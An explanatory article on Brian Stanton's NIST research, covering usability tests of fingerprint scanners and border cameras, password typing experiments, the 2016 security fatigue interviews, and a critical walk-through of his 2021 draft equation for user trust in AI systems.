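# Brian Stanton: from usability research at NIST to user trust in AI

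## Early work at NIST: how people use fingerprint scanners and cameras

Brian Stanton is a cognitive scientist who studied how people use security technology at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Interest in him now comes mainly from "Trust and Artificial Intelligence", a March 2021 draft report he wrote with Theodore Jensen. The report included an equation for how much a user trusts an AI system. NIST withdrew the draft on January 4, 2023. His earlier research dealt with fingerprint scanners, cameras and passwords, and he and his colleagues could watch people use a device and time them.

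NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and technical standards. Stanton worked in its Information Technology Laboratory, which covers computing. Much of his research appeared as NIST interagency or internal reports (NISTIRs), which present research findings and, unlike regulations, are not binding.

Little has been published about his career, and no full biography appears to exist. His author page at UXPA, a professional association for user experience specialists, is titled *Articles by Brian Stanton* and lists a master's degree in cognitive psychology from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the post of cognitive scientist at NIST. Neither UXPA nor NIST gives the year he joined the agency. NIST lists 46 publications under his name, going back at least to November 2006, but at least one study appears twice, once as a report and once as a later paper.

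Some of Stanton's early publications covered other subjects. In December 2006 he, Mary Theofanos and Nigel Bevan published a guide to the Common Industry Format, a standard layout for reporting usability tests. Two months later, he published a paper with Brian Antonishek and Jean Scholtz on robots for urban search and rescue. According to NIST, the agency had held three workshops where first responders defined and ranked their requirements for such robots.

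This work follows the international standard ISO 9241-11, which defines usability as the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals with a product in a particular setting. Usability has three measures. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely people do the task. Efficiency is the resources the task takes, usually time. Satisfaction is how people feel about it, which researchers usually learn by asking them. A product can do well on one measure and poorly on another, as often happened in the border studies.

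### Why border fingerprinting needed the research

Biometrics means identifying people by physical traits such as fingerprints or faces. In the mid-2000s, the largest American program that used biometrics on travelers was US-VISIT, in which the Department of Homeland Security took two index fingerprints and a photograph from most non-citizens entering the country. The department was about to switch from two fingers to ten. Travelers would press four fingers of one hand on the scanner at once (a "slap"), then four of the other, then the thumbs.

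The USA PATRIOT Act had made NIST responsible for developing and certifying biometric standards for checking foreign travelers. NIST had recommended taking ten prints and told Congress that this would take only slightly longer than taking two. Its past evaluations had measured the error rates of systems and algorithms, so they could not show whether this was true. In *Making Biometric Systems Usable Let's Not Forget the User*, Theofanos and Stanton (2007) pointed out that there were no usability guidelines for designers of biometric systems, although those for desktop and web software were well established. Homeland Security started a program with NIST to produce usability guidelines for biometric systems.

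Mary Theofanos, a computer scientist, led the project. NIST's *Usability for Biometric Systems* lists Stanton, Yee-Yin Choong, Charles Sheppard and Michelle Steves as the other four staff members, and includes the FBI and the State Department among the partners. Ross Micheals, Shahram Orandi and Nien-Fan Zhang co-wrote several of the fingerprint reports. Stanton was usually the second or a later author, so the findings below should be credited to the team rather than to him alone.

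### Ten fingerprints and three kinds of instruction

The best-known of these experiments is reported in *Usability Testing of Ten-Print Fingerprint Capture* (NISTIR 7403; Theofanos, Stanton and colleagues, 2007). It measured how long it takes to capture ten prints, how the form of the instructions affects people's performance, and what errors people make and how often. The researchers split 300 adults evenly among three kinds of instruction: a wordless poster, a silent 50-second video, and a script that a staff member read aloud. The participants then walked over to a scanner on their own. Paper covered its markings, leaving only the glass and three small lights visible, and the operator would not answer questions. A green light signaled the start, and participants had to keep their fingers down for five seconds, until it went out. They had three tries at each step.

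Equipment failures spoiled some records, leaving usable data for 284 people. The table shows average times and errors for those who finished.

| Instructions | People with usable data | Finished all three steps | Time to capture prints | Total time, with instructions | Errors per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken | 90 | 85 (94%) | 48 seconds | 152 seconds | 0.29 |
| Video | 98 | 85 (87%) | 51 seconds | 163 seconds | 0.33 |
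| Poster | 96 | 52 (54%) | 64 seconds | 146 seconds | 2.02 |

Government Technology's *How Long Does It Take to Take 10 Fingerprints?* gave a success rate of 93% in about 50 seconds for spoken and video instructions together, against 56% in 64 seconds for the poster. The times match the report, but 170 of the 188 people in the spoken and video groups finished, which is 90%, not 93%. The 56% appears in the report's text, although the counts in its tables work out to 54%. Either set of figures shows a very large gap between groups using identical hardware.

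The questionnaires and interviews explain much of the gap. In the poster group, 39% commented that they had not known when to lift their hand, which is hard to show in a still picture. Lifting it too early was the group's most common error. Many had only glanced at the poster, expecting someone to tell them more later. Some looked for a button that did not exist, because the thumb in the picture seemed to be pressing one.

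People who used the poster took longer at the scanner, but they had spent only about 31 seconds on the instructions, compared with 65 for speech and 87 for video. Over the whole process, the poster group was no slower than the spoken group and faster than the video group, although these times count only the people who succeeded, which makes the poster look better than it was. The poster's main problem was its failure rate. Theofanos and colleagues favored video for airports because a whole queue can watch it at once, whereas an officer has to repeat spoken instructions to each traveler, perhaps across a language barrier. They described video and spoken instructions as equally good because their times and error counts were similar. However, 13 people in the video group failed to finish, compared with 5 in the spoken group, and the team did not report a statistical test of that difference.

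Afterwards, 276 participants gave their prints again with an operator's help, and all but seven succeeded. The team concluded that operators are critical and can make up for bad instructions. That is plausible, but the participants had also just practiced, so the study cannot show how much of their success came from the help and how much from the practice.

The success rates could well be lower at an airport. All the participants spoke fluent English, 70% had given fingerprints before, and none had just come off a long flight. The authors said they had not tried to simulate a border crossing or its stress.

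### Counter height and scanner angle

Before the ten-print test, the team studied how high to place the scanner. Agencies were putting scanners on their existing counters, and at one US-VISIT site the counter was 46 inches high. In *Effects of Scanner Height on Fingerprint Capture*, Theofanos, Orandi and colleagues (2006) tested 75 NIST employees with a six-inch scanner on counters 26, 32, 36 and 42 inches high. At every height, each person gave both slaps, each thumb separately and both thumbs together.

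The best counter height depended on the measure of usability. People were fastest at 36 inches, the images were best at 26, and participants found 32 or 36 most comfortable. The team ruled out the 42-inch counter, the tallest it tested, because it did badly on all three measures. Some participants stood on tiptoe to reach the glass, and 45 of the 75 said placing both thumbs was especially difficult at that height. The counter already in use at the site the team measured was taller than 42 inches.

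The evidence for recommending 36 inches for speed is weaker than the summary suggests. Height had a significant effect only on the right-hand slap, and there only the difference between 26 and 36 inches was significant, with averages of 8.3 and 7.2 seconds. Because the study tested five tasks, one borderline result could easily be chance. The differences in image quality, which software scored from one (best) to five, are also less certain than they look, because the statistical test treated several images of the same finger as independent. They appeared mainly in the left slap and when both thumbs were scanned together. The discomfort at 42 inches is the study's most secure finding, and the poorer thumbprints at that height are consistent with it.

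Homeland Security could not lower its counters in time for the ten-print trials, and it hoped that tilting the scanner would help instead. In *Usability Testing of Height and Angles of Ten-Print Fingerprint Capture*, Theofanos, Stanton and colleagues (2008) tested angles of 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees on counters 39, 45 and 49 inches high with 126 NIST employees. Tilting had no significant effect on time or image quality, but it did affect comfort, depending on the heights of the counter and the person. A tall participant struggled with the steepest angle on the lowest counter, and a shorter one with a flat scanner on the highest. The team advised that tilting would please travelers but would not speed up the line.

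### Cameras that travelers did not recognize

A 2004 review of about 1.5 million US-VISIT photographs found that the traveler squarely faced the camera in only about 5%, and that 14% were unsuitable for automatic face recognition. For *Assessing Face Acquisition* (2008), Theofanos, Stanton and colleagues began by watching the entry lanes at Dulles airport, outside Washington, for four hours. Travelers lined up in front of the fingerprint scanner, with the camera off to one side. It was a webcam on a bendable arm, and many did not realize it was a camera. Several thought it was an iris scanner and leaned in to center one eye. It made no sound when it took a picture. The officer had to aim it while looking at a monitor placed to the side, and so could not keep watching the traveler's behavior, which is part of the job.

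The team proposed five changes: a camera that looks like a camera, a shutter click, an upright picture format, a layout that lets the operator see the traveler and the screen together, and marks on the floor to show where to stand. They tested the arrangement on 300 people. Every picture contained the person's face, and everyone was facing the camera.

That result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence for the five changes than it sounds. Participants sat in a chair instead of using marks on the floor, and the camera was a high-end digital model, much better than the webcam at Dulles. No comparison group used the old arrangement, and because all the changes were made at once, nobody can tell which mattered. In *Assessing Face Overlay*, Theofanos, Stanton and colleagues (2009) tested a single change, giving camera operators an on-screen outline to fit the face into. Operators framed faces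 clearly better with the outline than without it, and took no longer. Steves, Stanton and colleagues (2013) later returned to the confusion at Dulles, studying whether people can tell a camera from other devices and which features they use to do so.

### The person as part of the system

These studies informed a more general argument about what a biometric system is, which the team first set out for engineers in *Usability & Biometrics* (2008), a NIST handbook by Theofanos, Stanton and the consultant Cari Wolfson. The handbook begins with the usual diagram of the process, which shows only the technology, and replaces it with one in which the person and the system act on each other. Much of the first chapter consists of questions for designers, such as whether older people take longer to give a print, how someone who cannot see the poster will know what to do, and whether people understand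 where to put their fingers and can tell when the scan is over. The rest describes a cycle of studying the users and their surroundings, setting requirements, designing, and testing, with users involved from the start because late changes cost more.

*Biometrics Systems Include Users* (Theofanos, Micheals and Stanton, 2009) argues that the user should be treated as a component of a biometric system. The standard model, which the authors attribute to Wayman, starts with the "presentation" of a trait to a sensor and leaves out the person presenting it. They granted that the model gives engineers a shared vocabulary. But a person has to present the fingerprint, and how well they do it depends on their behavior, cognition, perception and body measurements.

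Treating the user as part of the system mostly changes what counts as a failure. Suppose a traveler lifts a hand after three seconds and no print results. Under the standard model, the error rate is unaffected because the system had nothing to process. If the user is part of the system, the system has failed and its instructions need fixing. The ten-print experiment is the strongest evidence for the second view, since changing only the instructions raised the completion rate from 54% to 94%. The older model is still useful for comparing two matching algorithms, because an engineer doing that wants to hold the people constant. If the model includes them, the results depend on who turned up and how tall the counter was. Until then, NIST had mostly tested algorithms rather than whole systems.

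A few years later, Stanton's team tested prototype contactless fingerprint scanners, which Homeland Security had paid for to avoid spreading germs and to save time. In *Usability Testing of a Contactless Fingerprint Device*, Stanton, Theofanos and colleagues (2016) had 61 NIST employees use one prototype and an ordinary scanner, first with no instructions, then after a video, then with spoken help. Users of the prototype had to hold a hand inside it and line up each finger with an outline on a display. The prototype was slower, captured fewer prints unless someone gave spoken instructions, and was less popular. In the second part of the study, Stanton and colleagues gave 60 employees a different prototype, with a slot to pass the hand through. They judged the technology viable because it worked when people used it correctly, but they found several usability problems. In both reports, the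 team discussed people's expectation, from using older machines, that they had to touch the glass to give a fingerprint.

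## Passwords and the 2016 study of security fatigue

Stanton's password research, like the fingerprint studies, began from a concern with how ordinary people manage what a security system requires of them. Security specialists want passwords to be long and to mix capitals, numbers and symbols, which makes them harder to guess. In 2014 Stanton and his colleagues published two experiments on the burden such passwords place on the person typing them.

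### Random passwords on desktops and phones

Stanton and Greene (2014), in *Character Strings, Memory and Passwords*, gave people ten random strings to learn, two each of 6 (such as 5c2'Qe), 8, 10, 12 and 14 characters. Participants studied a string for as long as they liked, typed it correctly once to show they knew it, and then typed it ten more times with asterisks hiding the characters. After the last string, they took a surprise test, typing as many of the ten as they could remember.

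Thirty people from the Washington area took part, and 45 at University College London, most of them aged 18 to 27. Seven of the Washington group ran out of time, which should leave 23, but the paper's tables cover 24. The times below run from first seeing a string to typing it for the tenth time.

| Length of string | Washington group, average | London group, average |
|---|---|---|
| 6 characters | 2.5 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
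| 8 characters | 3.1 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| 10 characters | 4.5 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 12 characters | 6.2 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| 14 characters | 8.1 minutes | 5.1 minutes |

Times climbed more steeply after eight characters. Stanton and Greene connected this to the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that short-term memory holds about seven items, give or take two. The pattern fits, but everyone saw the strings in almost the same order, so the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of practice. The London group took longer over six characters than over eight, perhaps because the first string had six and people were still getting used to the program. The surprise test is better evidence that people held the strings only in short-term memory. Of 69 people, 33 recalled just one string and eight recalled none, and the strings they did recall were mostly from the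 last two they had typed.

The two groups made 1,027 errors, 45% of them involving the shift key, such as typing a small letter for a capital. Many symbols also need the shift key. People are therefore likely to mistype the characters that password rules require, and some systems lock them out after three attempts. Stanton and Greene suggested that some organizations reconsider that limit. They acknowledged that random strings are somewhat artificial, since people often choose passwords that mean something to them.

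Greene, Gallagher and colleagues (2014), with Stanton as third author, ran the test on touchscreens. *Measuring the Usability and Security of Permuted Passwords on Mobile Platforms* (Greene, Kelsey and Franklin, 2016) reports that their participants used an iPhone 4S and an iPad 2, and typed ten passwords ten times each before the same surprise test. A phone shows letters, numbers and symbols on separate keyboards, so anyone typing a mixed password has to keep switching. People hit a neighboring key significantly more often on the phone than on the tablet because the phone's keys are smaller. They commonly confused the letter o with a zero on both desktops and mobile devices, which suggests that the password causes this error.

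Greene, Franklin and Kelsey (2015) reported totals of 2,100 errors on the phone and 513 on the desktop in *Tap On, Tap Off*. The desktop figure is about the average of the 471 and 556 errors made by the two groups in the earlier experiment. Totals depend on how many people were typing, so "four times as many errors" is not a rate per person. Greene, Gallagher and colleagues concluded only that it may be unwise to apply desktop password rules to phones without considering the device.

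### Forty interviews about computer security

The interviews behind "Security Fatigue" took place before either experiment. From January to March 2011, NIST researchers spoke to 40 people for about an hour each, 27 around Washington, D.C., and 13 in central Pennsylvania. They recruited participants by email and through a newspaper advertisement, and paid each person $50. The participants were 21 to 79 years old. All but two had some college education, and only one worked in the technology industry.

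The interviews were semi-structured: the interviewer had a list of questions but could follow up on the answers. The questions covered what people did online, what they believed about security and privacy, and whether they knew common security terms, icons and tools, but none were about fatigue. For example, according to ASIS International's *Pay Attention!*, people were asked how often they changed their passwords and how they felt about cybersecurity.

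The team first used the interviews to advise a national awareness campaign. In *Basing Cybersecurity Training on User Perceptions*, Furman, Theofanos and colleagues (2012) concluded that people knew about online threats and worried about them, but lacked the full set of skills to protect themselves. In *Privacy and Security in the Brave New World*, Prettyman, Furman and colleagues (2015) searched the same interviews for mental models, people's simplified ideas of how something works. They identified eight, including a fatalistic model (an attacker who wants to get in will get in), an optimistic one (nothing bad has happened so far) and "not my job" (the bank will take care of it). Most participants switched between several models, sometimes within one answer.

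### How the team arrived at fatigue

Between those two papers the team gained a sociologist, Sandra Spickard Prettyman. *The Power of Qualitative Methods* (Furman, Prettyman and colleagues, 2016) describes the change. The three NIST researchers, including Stanton, had begun by counting answers. For instance, thirteen people said protecting their information was the bank's or the store's responsibility, and five said they changed their passwords or used more complex ones. The researchers felt the counts missed something, and they had no idea what to do with a participant who said anyone wanting to steal their message about blueberry muffins could go ahead.

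Prettyman taught the others a three-week course in qualitative methods, using their own transcripts. She also had them write down their research questions, which they had never formally done, and they found that each had a slightly different idea of what the study was about. They then coded the interviews, labeling passages so that similar ones could be compared, using a codebook that defined each label and when to use it. Everyone coded the same four transcripts by hand and compared results, then two people coded each of the others. They labeled the muffin remark "lack of value", meaning the belief that one has nothing worth stealing.

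The idea of fatigue came from passages labeled "resignation" and "loss of control", in which Prettyman sensed weariness. The other researchers were unsure, because participants had not mentioned being fatigued, but the discussion persuaded them. They recoded the data and found fatigue in 25 of the 40 interviews, according to the paper, as quoted in Internet Society's *'Security Fatigue' Complicates the Battle Against Data Breaches* (2016).

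### From too many decisions to giving up

"Security Fatigue", by Stanton, Theofanos, Prettyman and Furman, appeared in the magazine *IT Professional* in the fall of 2016. It defines security fatigue as a weariness of, or reluctance to deal with, computer security. Some participants used similar words. "I get tired of remembering my username and passwords," said one, whom NIST quoted in its press release, *'Security Fatigue' Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly*.

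The proposed mechanism is decision fatigue, in which people make worse decisions after having to make too many. Passwords, software updates and certificate warnings are all "decision points", as Theofanos put it in Dark Reading's *Decision-making overload with passwords, certificates, software updates frustrates users* (2016). Stanton told ASIS International that beyond a certain threshold, people had no capacity left for security decisions.

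Decision fatigue then leads to security fatigue, and people feel resigned and no longer in control. In that state they avoid decisions, take the easiest option, act on impulse or ignore the rules. The authors also thought that fatigue strengthens people's belief that following security advice has no benefit, which affects how they weigh its benefit against its burden. Experience does little to correct that belief. Theofanos pointed out that someone who changes a password every 30 days may still be hacked, and Stanton added that people get no feedback for doing security right.

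The authors made three recommendations:

- Limit the number of security decisions users have to make.
- Make the right action easy to choose.
- Design systems so that decisions are consistent wherever possible.

Their workplace example was letting employees log in with either a password or an identification card. That could make logging in easier, although choosing between the two is itself a small decision. *How 'Security Fatigue' Affects Our Choices Online*, an eWeek article that McNeil (2016) reposted, raised the broader problem that users have to trust companies to decide well if companies make more of the decisions. The article still favored the recommendations, arguing that a large company has more expertise than almost any of its users. The interviews could suggest these remedies but could not show whether a simpler system would make people less weary, since nobody tried one.

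### What the interviews can support

None of the questions mentioned fatigue, so the interviewers are unlikely to have suggested the idea. The study is good evidence that many of these 40 people were fed up with computer security in 2011.

It is much weaker evidence for the mechanism. The team did not count how many security decisions anyone faced, or compare people who faced many with people who faced few. The argument is also somewhat circular. The researchers inferred fatigue largely from passages about resignation and loss of control, so those passages cannot also show that fatigue causes them. People can be resigned without being tired. Some participants asked how they could protect their data when large organizations were being hacked, which is a reason for pessimism even for someone with few passwords. One man's comment that he had become "desensitized" to warnings illustrates the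 fatalistic model in the 2015 paper, and what appears to be the same comment illustrates fatigue in the 2016 one.

The press release claimed more than the data supported. Its headline hedges with "can" and "suggests" when it says fatigue makes people "act recklessly", but its text states that fatigue often leads to risky behavior at work and at home. The researchers had only what people told them in hour-long conversations, and did not watch anyone use a computer or check anyone's passwords. Some of what they heard is also evidence against the claim. One woman insisted that privacy no longer existed but said she used strong passwords and a firewall, though she later admitted to relying on a generic password. Prettyman and colleagues noted that many of those who doubted online privacy still took precautions.

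Other research on decision fatigue does not clearly predict recklessness either. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study in which nurses made more conservative decisions the longer they had gone without a break and the more decisions they had made. A tired nurse who decides cautiously and a tired computer user who reuses a password may both be choosing the easiest option. If so, the effect of fatigue depends on which option is easiest. That would support the recommendation to make the secure choice the easy one, but it would also mean that the headline is too simple.

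Stanton also generalized too far when he said the finding was that "the general public is suffering from security fatigue". Even with a random sample, the figure of 25 in 40 would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 percentage points, and these were paid volunteers from two areas. The interviews were more than five years old when the paper came out.

### Follow-up and later measurements

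Stanton presented the idea before the paper appeared. The program for USENIX's *Workshop on Security Fatigue*, held in June 2016, lists him as giving the introduction and leading a discussion of NIST's findings. He spoke on the subject again in February 2019, in a talk titled *Security Fatigue* at a forum for federal computer security managers.

NIST planned further interviews with cybersecurity professionals, with employees who handle other people's personal data, and with workers for whom security is a side issue. Theofanos, Stanton and colleagues (2017) recruited cybersecurity experts with at least five years' experience from three federal agencies. NIST's list of papers, *User Perceptions & Behaviors*, includes a 2023 study of people who look after personal data, which Stanton did not co-author. These projects widened the range of people interviewed, but they were not designed to measure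 how common security fatigue is or what effects it has.

Researchers in information systems have since tried to measure security fatigue, mostly among employees. *Examining formation and alleviation of information security fatigue* (2024) surveyed 386 people whose employers had security policies, to find out whether the policies' demands cause fatigue and what might relieve it. Mohsin and Palvia (2024), in *Unraveling the Role of Fatigue in Cybersecurity Behavior*, studied workers outside IT and warned that a strong security culture might not reduce risk once staff are fatigued. The closest test of the 2016 paper's claim about behavior is *Security fatigue: manifestation of emotional exhaustion and cynicism by depletion of self-regulation capacity*, which uses data from 298 respondents. It treats fatigue as emotional exhaustion combined with cynicism about security, and links it to laxer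 compliance with security rules. The University at Albany publicized this work in March 2026 with Parker's *Study: 'Security Fatigue' May Weaken Digital Defenses*.

These studies support the broad idea that security demands wear people down and that worn-down people comply less. They offer less support for the mechanism that Stanton and his co-authors proposed, because an employee can be exhausted by an employer's policies without having made too many decisions, and cynicism differs from a depleted capacity to decide. Studies of employees also cannot show how many people feel this way when they bank or shop at home. There is more agreement on remedies. *Factors Contributing to Cybersecurity Fatigue* (2025) recommends streamlining security so that it interrupts work less, along with training based on real examples.

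### NIST's current password rules

NIST's requirements for services that check passwords are in SP 800-63B, part of its digital identity guidelines, which it last revised in 2025. A password must have at least 15 characters if it is the only safeguard, or at least eight if it is used with a second factor, such as a security key. Services may not require a mixture of character types or make people change passwords on a schedule, but they must force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised a password. They must also allow password managers and reject passwords that are common or known to have leaked.

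Users therefore face fewer rules but have to choose longer passwords. Dropping compulsory symbols is consistent with what Stanton and Greene found about typing errors. The 15-character minimum seems harder to reconcile with their results on length, but they tested random strings, and a phrase of ordinary words is much easier to remember. This partial agreement does not show that NIST based the rules on these experiments. The rules on scheduled changes conflict with what Theofanos suggested to Dark Reading in 2016, that helping people update their passwords regularly would build good habits.

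### Trust among the researchers and in websites

Trust appears in Stanton's published work five years before the draft on AI, in the article on qualitative methods, whose full title ends with "Exploring Cybersecurity and Trust". The trust it discusses is mostly between the researchers. Prettyman doubted that people trained in measurement would accept interpretation as evidence, and they suspected that her methods were not rigorous. The team's computer scientist regarded qualitative analysis as "hand waving" until she had been through the whole process. The authors distinguished trust from faith, which they defined as trust without evidence, and wrote that the NIST researchers had needed evidence before they could rely on the method.

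The interviews also touched on user trust, which Stanton later studied in relation to AI. Thirteen of the 40 participants said they protected themselves by shopping at established or trusted online stores. Prettyman and colleagues observed that people who relied on a store's reputation did not explain how it made the site more secure, and often went by a feeling. Their trust might have been well placed, but it was based on their impression of the store rather than knowledge of its security.

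## The 2021 draft on trust in AI and its equation

Stanton's later work on AI treats trust in a system much like the shoppers' trust in familiar online stores. In both cases, trust depends on people's perception, which may not match the actual quality.

The work was part of a federal effort on AI standards that began in February 2019 with an executive order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). One of its five principles was that the United States must foster public trust in AI. The order gave NIST 180 days to plan how federal agencies should help develop technical standards for trustworthy AI systems. NIST delivered its plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), that August. In it, NIST described greater trust as a key to faster adoption but acknowledged that people had only a limited ability to measure how trustworthy AI systems were.

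Stanton and Jensen's draft is dated March 2, 2021. NIST announced it on May 19 and took public comments until July 30. The issue for Stanton was whether human trust in AI can be measured and, if so, how to measure it accurately and appropriately. He thought this mattered because AI adoption would slow or halt without trust. He also thought many things could influence a person's trust, including science fiction and skeptical friends or relatives.

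Unlike the fingerprint and password studies, the draft contains no new data. Stanton told NIST that the model was "all based on others' research" and on principles of cognition, and he asked scientists to suggest experiments that could validate it.

### Why people may not trust a trustworthy system

The argument begins with the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that trust reduces complexity. The editors of Luhmann's *Trust and Power* (2017), an English edition of two books from the 1960s and 1970s, explain that the future holds far more possibilities than can ever come about, and that someone who tried to prepare for all of them could never act. Trust lets people set most of them aside. Stanton and Jensen (2021) applied this idea to AI in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*. A user cannot follow how an AI system finds patterns in huge amounts of data, and may get a different answer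 tomorrow if the system has learned something by then. The user therefore has to decide whether to trust it.

Distrust can be useful too. The authors described experiments in which people had to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Most people guess that each number is two more than the last, test only sequences that fit that guess, and never discover that the rule allows any rising sequence. People who were distrustful by temperament, or whom the experimenters had made distrustful, more often tried sequences that broke their own guess.

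For the causes of trust, the draft relies mainly on a model of trust between people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor it. How much people trust someone depends partly on their general propensity to trust and partly on three perceptions:

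- **Ability:** the other party has the skills for the task in question.
- **Benevolence:** the other party wants to do good to the person who trusts them.
- **Integrity:** the other party keeps to principles that this person accepts.

Their definition covers parties that people perceive as acting with a will of their own, so applying it to software needs justification. Stanton and Jensen drew on two lines of research. Clifford Nass and his colleagues had found that people treat computers socially, for example by being polite to them, even when the users are experienced and the interface is plain text. The human factors researcher Bonnie Muir had pointed out that some people used automated banking machines and others did not, although the machines were the same, so the difference had to be in the people. Later experiments showed that operators could report how much they trusted an automated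 system, and that they relied more on systems they trusted. In a simulated industrial process, any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered operators' trust, even if it did not affect the overall result.

These findings separate trust from trustworthiness. Trustworthiness means that a system's properties justify relying on it. Stanton and Jensen traced the engineering use of the word to a 2002 email in which Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff that customers should always be able to count on its systems being available and secure. Trust is a user's attitude, and the system's properties affect it only as far as the user perceives them. A system can therefore meet all its technical requirements without a user trusting it.

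People can also trust automation too much. *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See that the draft cites, describes how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the automated navigation failed. It also describes paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost their benefits. Lee and See wanted calibrated trust, which matches what the automation can do, but an equation for how much people trust a system cannot show whether they trust it too much. Stanton and Jensen acknowledged that too much trust leaves people open to exploitation, but said they hoped research on trust would help large parts of the population accept and use AI.

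Stanton's claim about adoption also needs a qualification. Mayer and colleagues noted that people may cooperate with someone they do not trust if they have no alternative or if outside controls protect them. An employee whose company has bought an AI system may have no alternative to using it. Lee and See wrote that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it.

### The equation

Stanton and Jensen wrote a user's trust as T(u, s, a), the trust of user *u* in system *s* in context *a*. They built it up from five formulas:

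- T = UTP × PST
- PST = UX × PTT
- PTT = the sum of *p* × *s* over nine characteristics
- *p* = *q* ÷ the sum of all nine *q* ratings
- *s* = *m* ÷ *r*

(The *s* in the last three formulas is sufficiency, not the system.)

**User Trust Potential (UTP)** is what a person brings to any AI system, such as personality, cultural beliefs, age, gender, technical competence and experience with other AI. It corresponds to propensity in the 1995 model. A person with a UTP of 0 distrusts every AI system, while for a person with a UTP of 1, trust depends entirely on how trustworthy the system seems.

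**Perceived System Trustworthiness (PST)** is how trustworthy the system seems to a given user in a given context. It consists of user experience (the "front end") and the user's judgment of the technology (the "back end").

The main component of **user experience (UX)** is usability, Stanton's older subject, with the same three measures as in the fingerprint studies. The equation requires a single UX value, so the authors pointed to methods of combining the measures, including the Single Usability Metric, which merges task time, errors, completion and satisfaction. They did not know which measures affect trust most.

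**Perceived Technical Trustworthiness (PTT)** covers nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. The first eight appear in the same order in NIST's 2019 plan. The draft added privacy, which the plan had grouped with ethics and governance under nontechnical standards. It multiplied each characteristic's pertinence by its sufficiency.

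**Pertinence (*p*)** is how much a characteristic matters to the user in the context. The user rates each characteristic from 1 to 10, and dividing each rating, *q*, by the sum of the ratings gives its pertinence, so the pertinences add up to 1. If only two characteristics matter, and matter equally, each has a pertinence of 0.5. The division discards how much the user cares overall, so someone who rates all nine characteristics at 10 gets the same weights as someone who rates them all at 1.

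**Sufficiency (*s*)** is how good the characteristic's measured value, *m*, seems given the risk, *r*. In the examples, *m* is a percentage and *r* runs from 1 (low risk) to 10 (high risk).

The authors called the equation illustrative. They began with unspecified functions, then chose multiplication and independent terms for simplicity. In a footnote, they acknowledged that people with a high UTP might also see particular systems as more trustworthy, in which case the two terms would not be independent. They described T as the likelihood that the user will trust the system, but warned against treating it as a literal probability. On its project page, NIST presented the equation as a way to show what the various factors contribute, and left precise measurement to later research.

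Stanton and Jensen listed seven research questions: what attributes make up UTP, which measures of user experience influence trust, how they do so, how researchers should measure pertinence, what the criterion for sufficiency is, what scale it uses, and how people should rate risk. These questions cover every input to the equation except the measured values, which were to come from standards that other groups at NIST were still developing. Without those answers and standards, nobody could have used the draft to measure a real person's trust.

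The model also leaves out parts of the research behind it. The draft accepts Luhmann's view that trust and distrust are not opposites, and cites work suggesting that healthy working relationships often have plenty of both. A single score from 0 to 1 cannot represent that. The equation also does not describe change over time, although Mayer and colleagues expected each good or bad outcome to alter how people see the other party. Benevolence has no clear counterpart among the nine characteristics. A music service could be accurate, reliable and secure while favoring the songs that earn its owner the most money. Objectivity comes closest to covering that case, but it is not the same as wanting to do the listener good.

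### A doctor and a music listener

The draft applies the model to two invented users. One is a 56-year-old doctor in a critical care unit who receives diagnoses from an AI system. She is cautious, has little technical competence and has used AI a lot, and the draft sets the risk at 10. The other is a 26-year-old student who gets music suggestions on a college campus. He is adventurous and technically skilled but has little experience with AI, and the risk is 2.

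The doctor rates explainability, safety and accountability highest, because she must explain the diagnosis to the patient and take full responsibility for it. The student cares most about accuracy, reliability and resiliency. He wants music he likes, whenever he wants it, from a system that adapts when he rejects a song.

Both systems are 90% accurate, so sufficiency is 0.90 ÷ 10 = 0.090 for the doctor and 0.90 ÷ 2 = 0.450 for the student. Stanton and Jensen multiply sufficiency by pertinence and find that accuracy contributes 0.011 to the doctor's PTT and 0.092 to the student's. They attribute the difference to the lower risk of a bad song and to accuracy's larger share of the student's concern.

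The draft does not work out the other eight characteristics. The contributions and totals in this table are not in the draft but come from applying its formulas to its ratings and measured values.

| Characteristic | Doctor's rating | Medical system's value | Contribution | Student's rating | Music system's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 90% | 0.012 | 9 | 90% | 0.092 |
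| Reliability | 9 | 95% | 0.013 | 9 | 95% | 0.097 |
| Resiliency | 9 | 85% | 0.012 | 9 | 85% | 0.087 |
| Objectivity | 3 | 100% | 0.005 | 3 | 0% | 0 |
| Security | 3 | 99% | 0.005 | 3 | 30% | 0.010 |
| Explainability | 10 | 75% | 0.012 | 2 | 2% | under 0.001 |
| Safety | 10 | 85% | 0.013 | 2 | 5% | 0.001 |
| Accountability | 10 | 0% | 0 | 2 | 0% | 0 |
| Privacy | 2 | 80% | 0.002 | 5 | 0% | 0 |
| **Total (PTT)** | **65** | | **0.074** | **44** | | **0.288** |

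The doctor's figure for accuracy is given here as 0.012, not 0.011, because of an error in the draft. Her rating of 9 out of a total of 65 gives a pertinence of 0.138, but the draft gives 0.1238, rounded to 0.12. It also gives 3/65 as 0.07 instead of 0.046. These errors hardly affect the total, which is 0.073 with the printed weights.

Neither example yields a value for T, because the authors gave no UTP for either user and no score for user experience. If both numbers were 0.8 for both users, T would be about 0.05 for the doctor and 0.18 for the student. Those inputs are arbitrary, but they show how quickly repeated multiplication by fractions lowers T.

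### What follows from the arithmetic

Before the division by risk, the medical system scores higher by its own user's standards, with a weighted average of 74% compared with 58% for the music system, which scores zero on objectivity, accountability and privacy. The medical system's PTT is lower only because its average is divided by 10 instead of 2. NIST illustrated its announcement with two systems that score the same on all nine characteristics but differ in risk. That would have been a cleaner example for the draft, whose two systems have the same values for only four characteristics.

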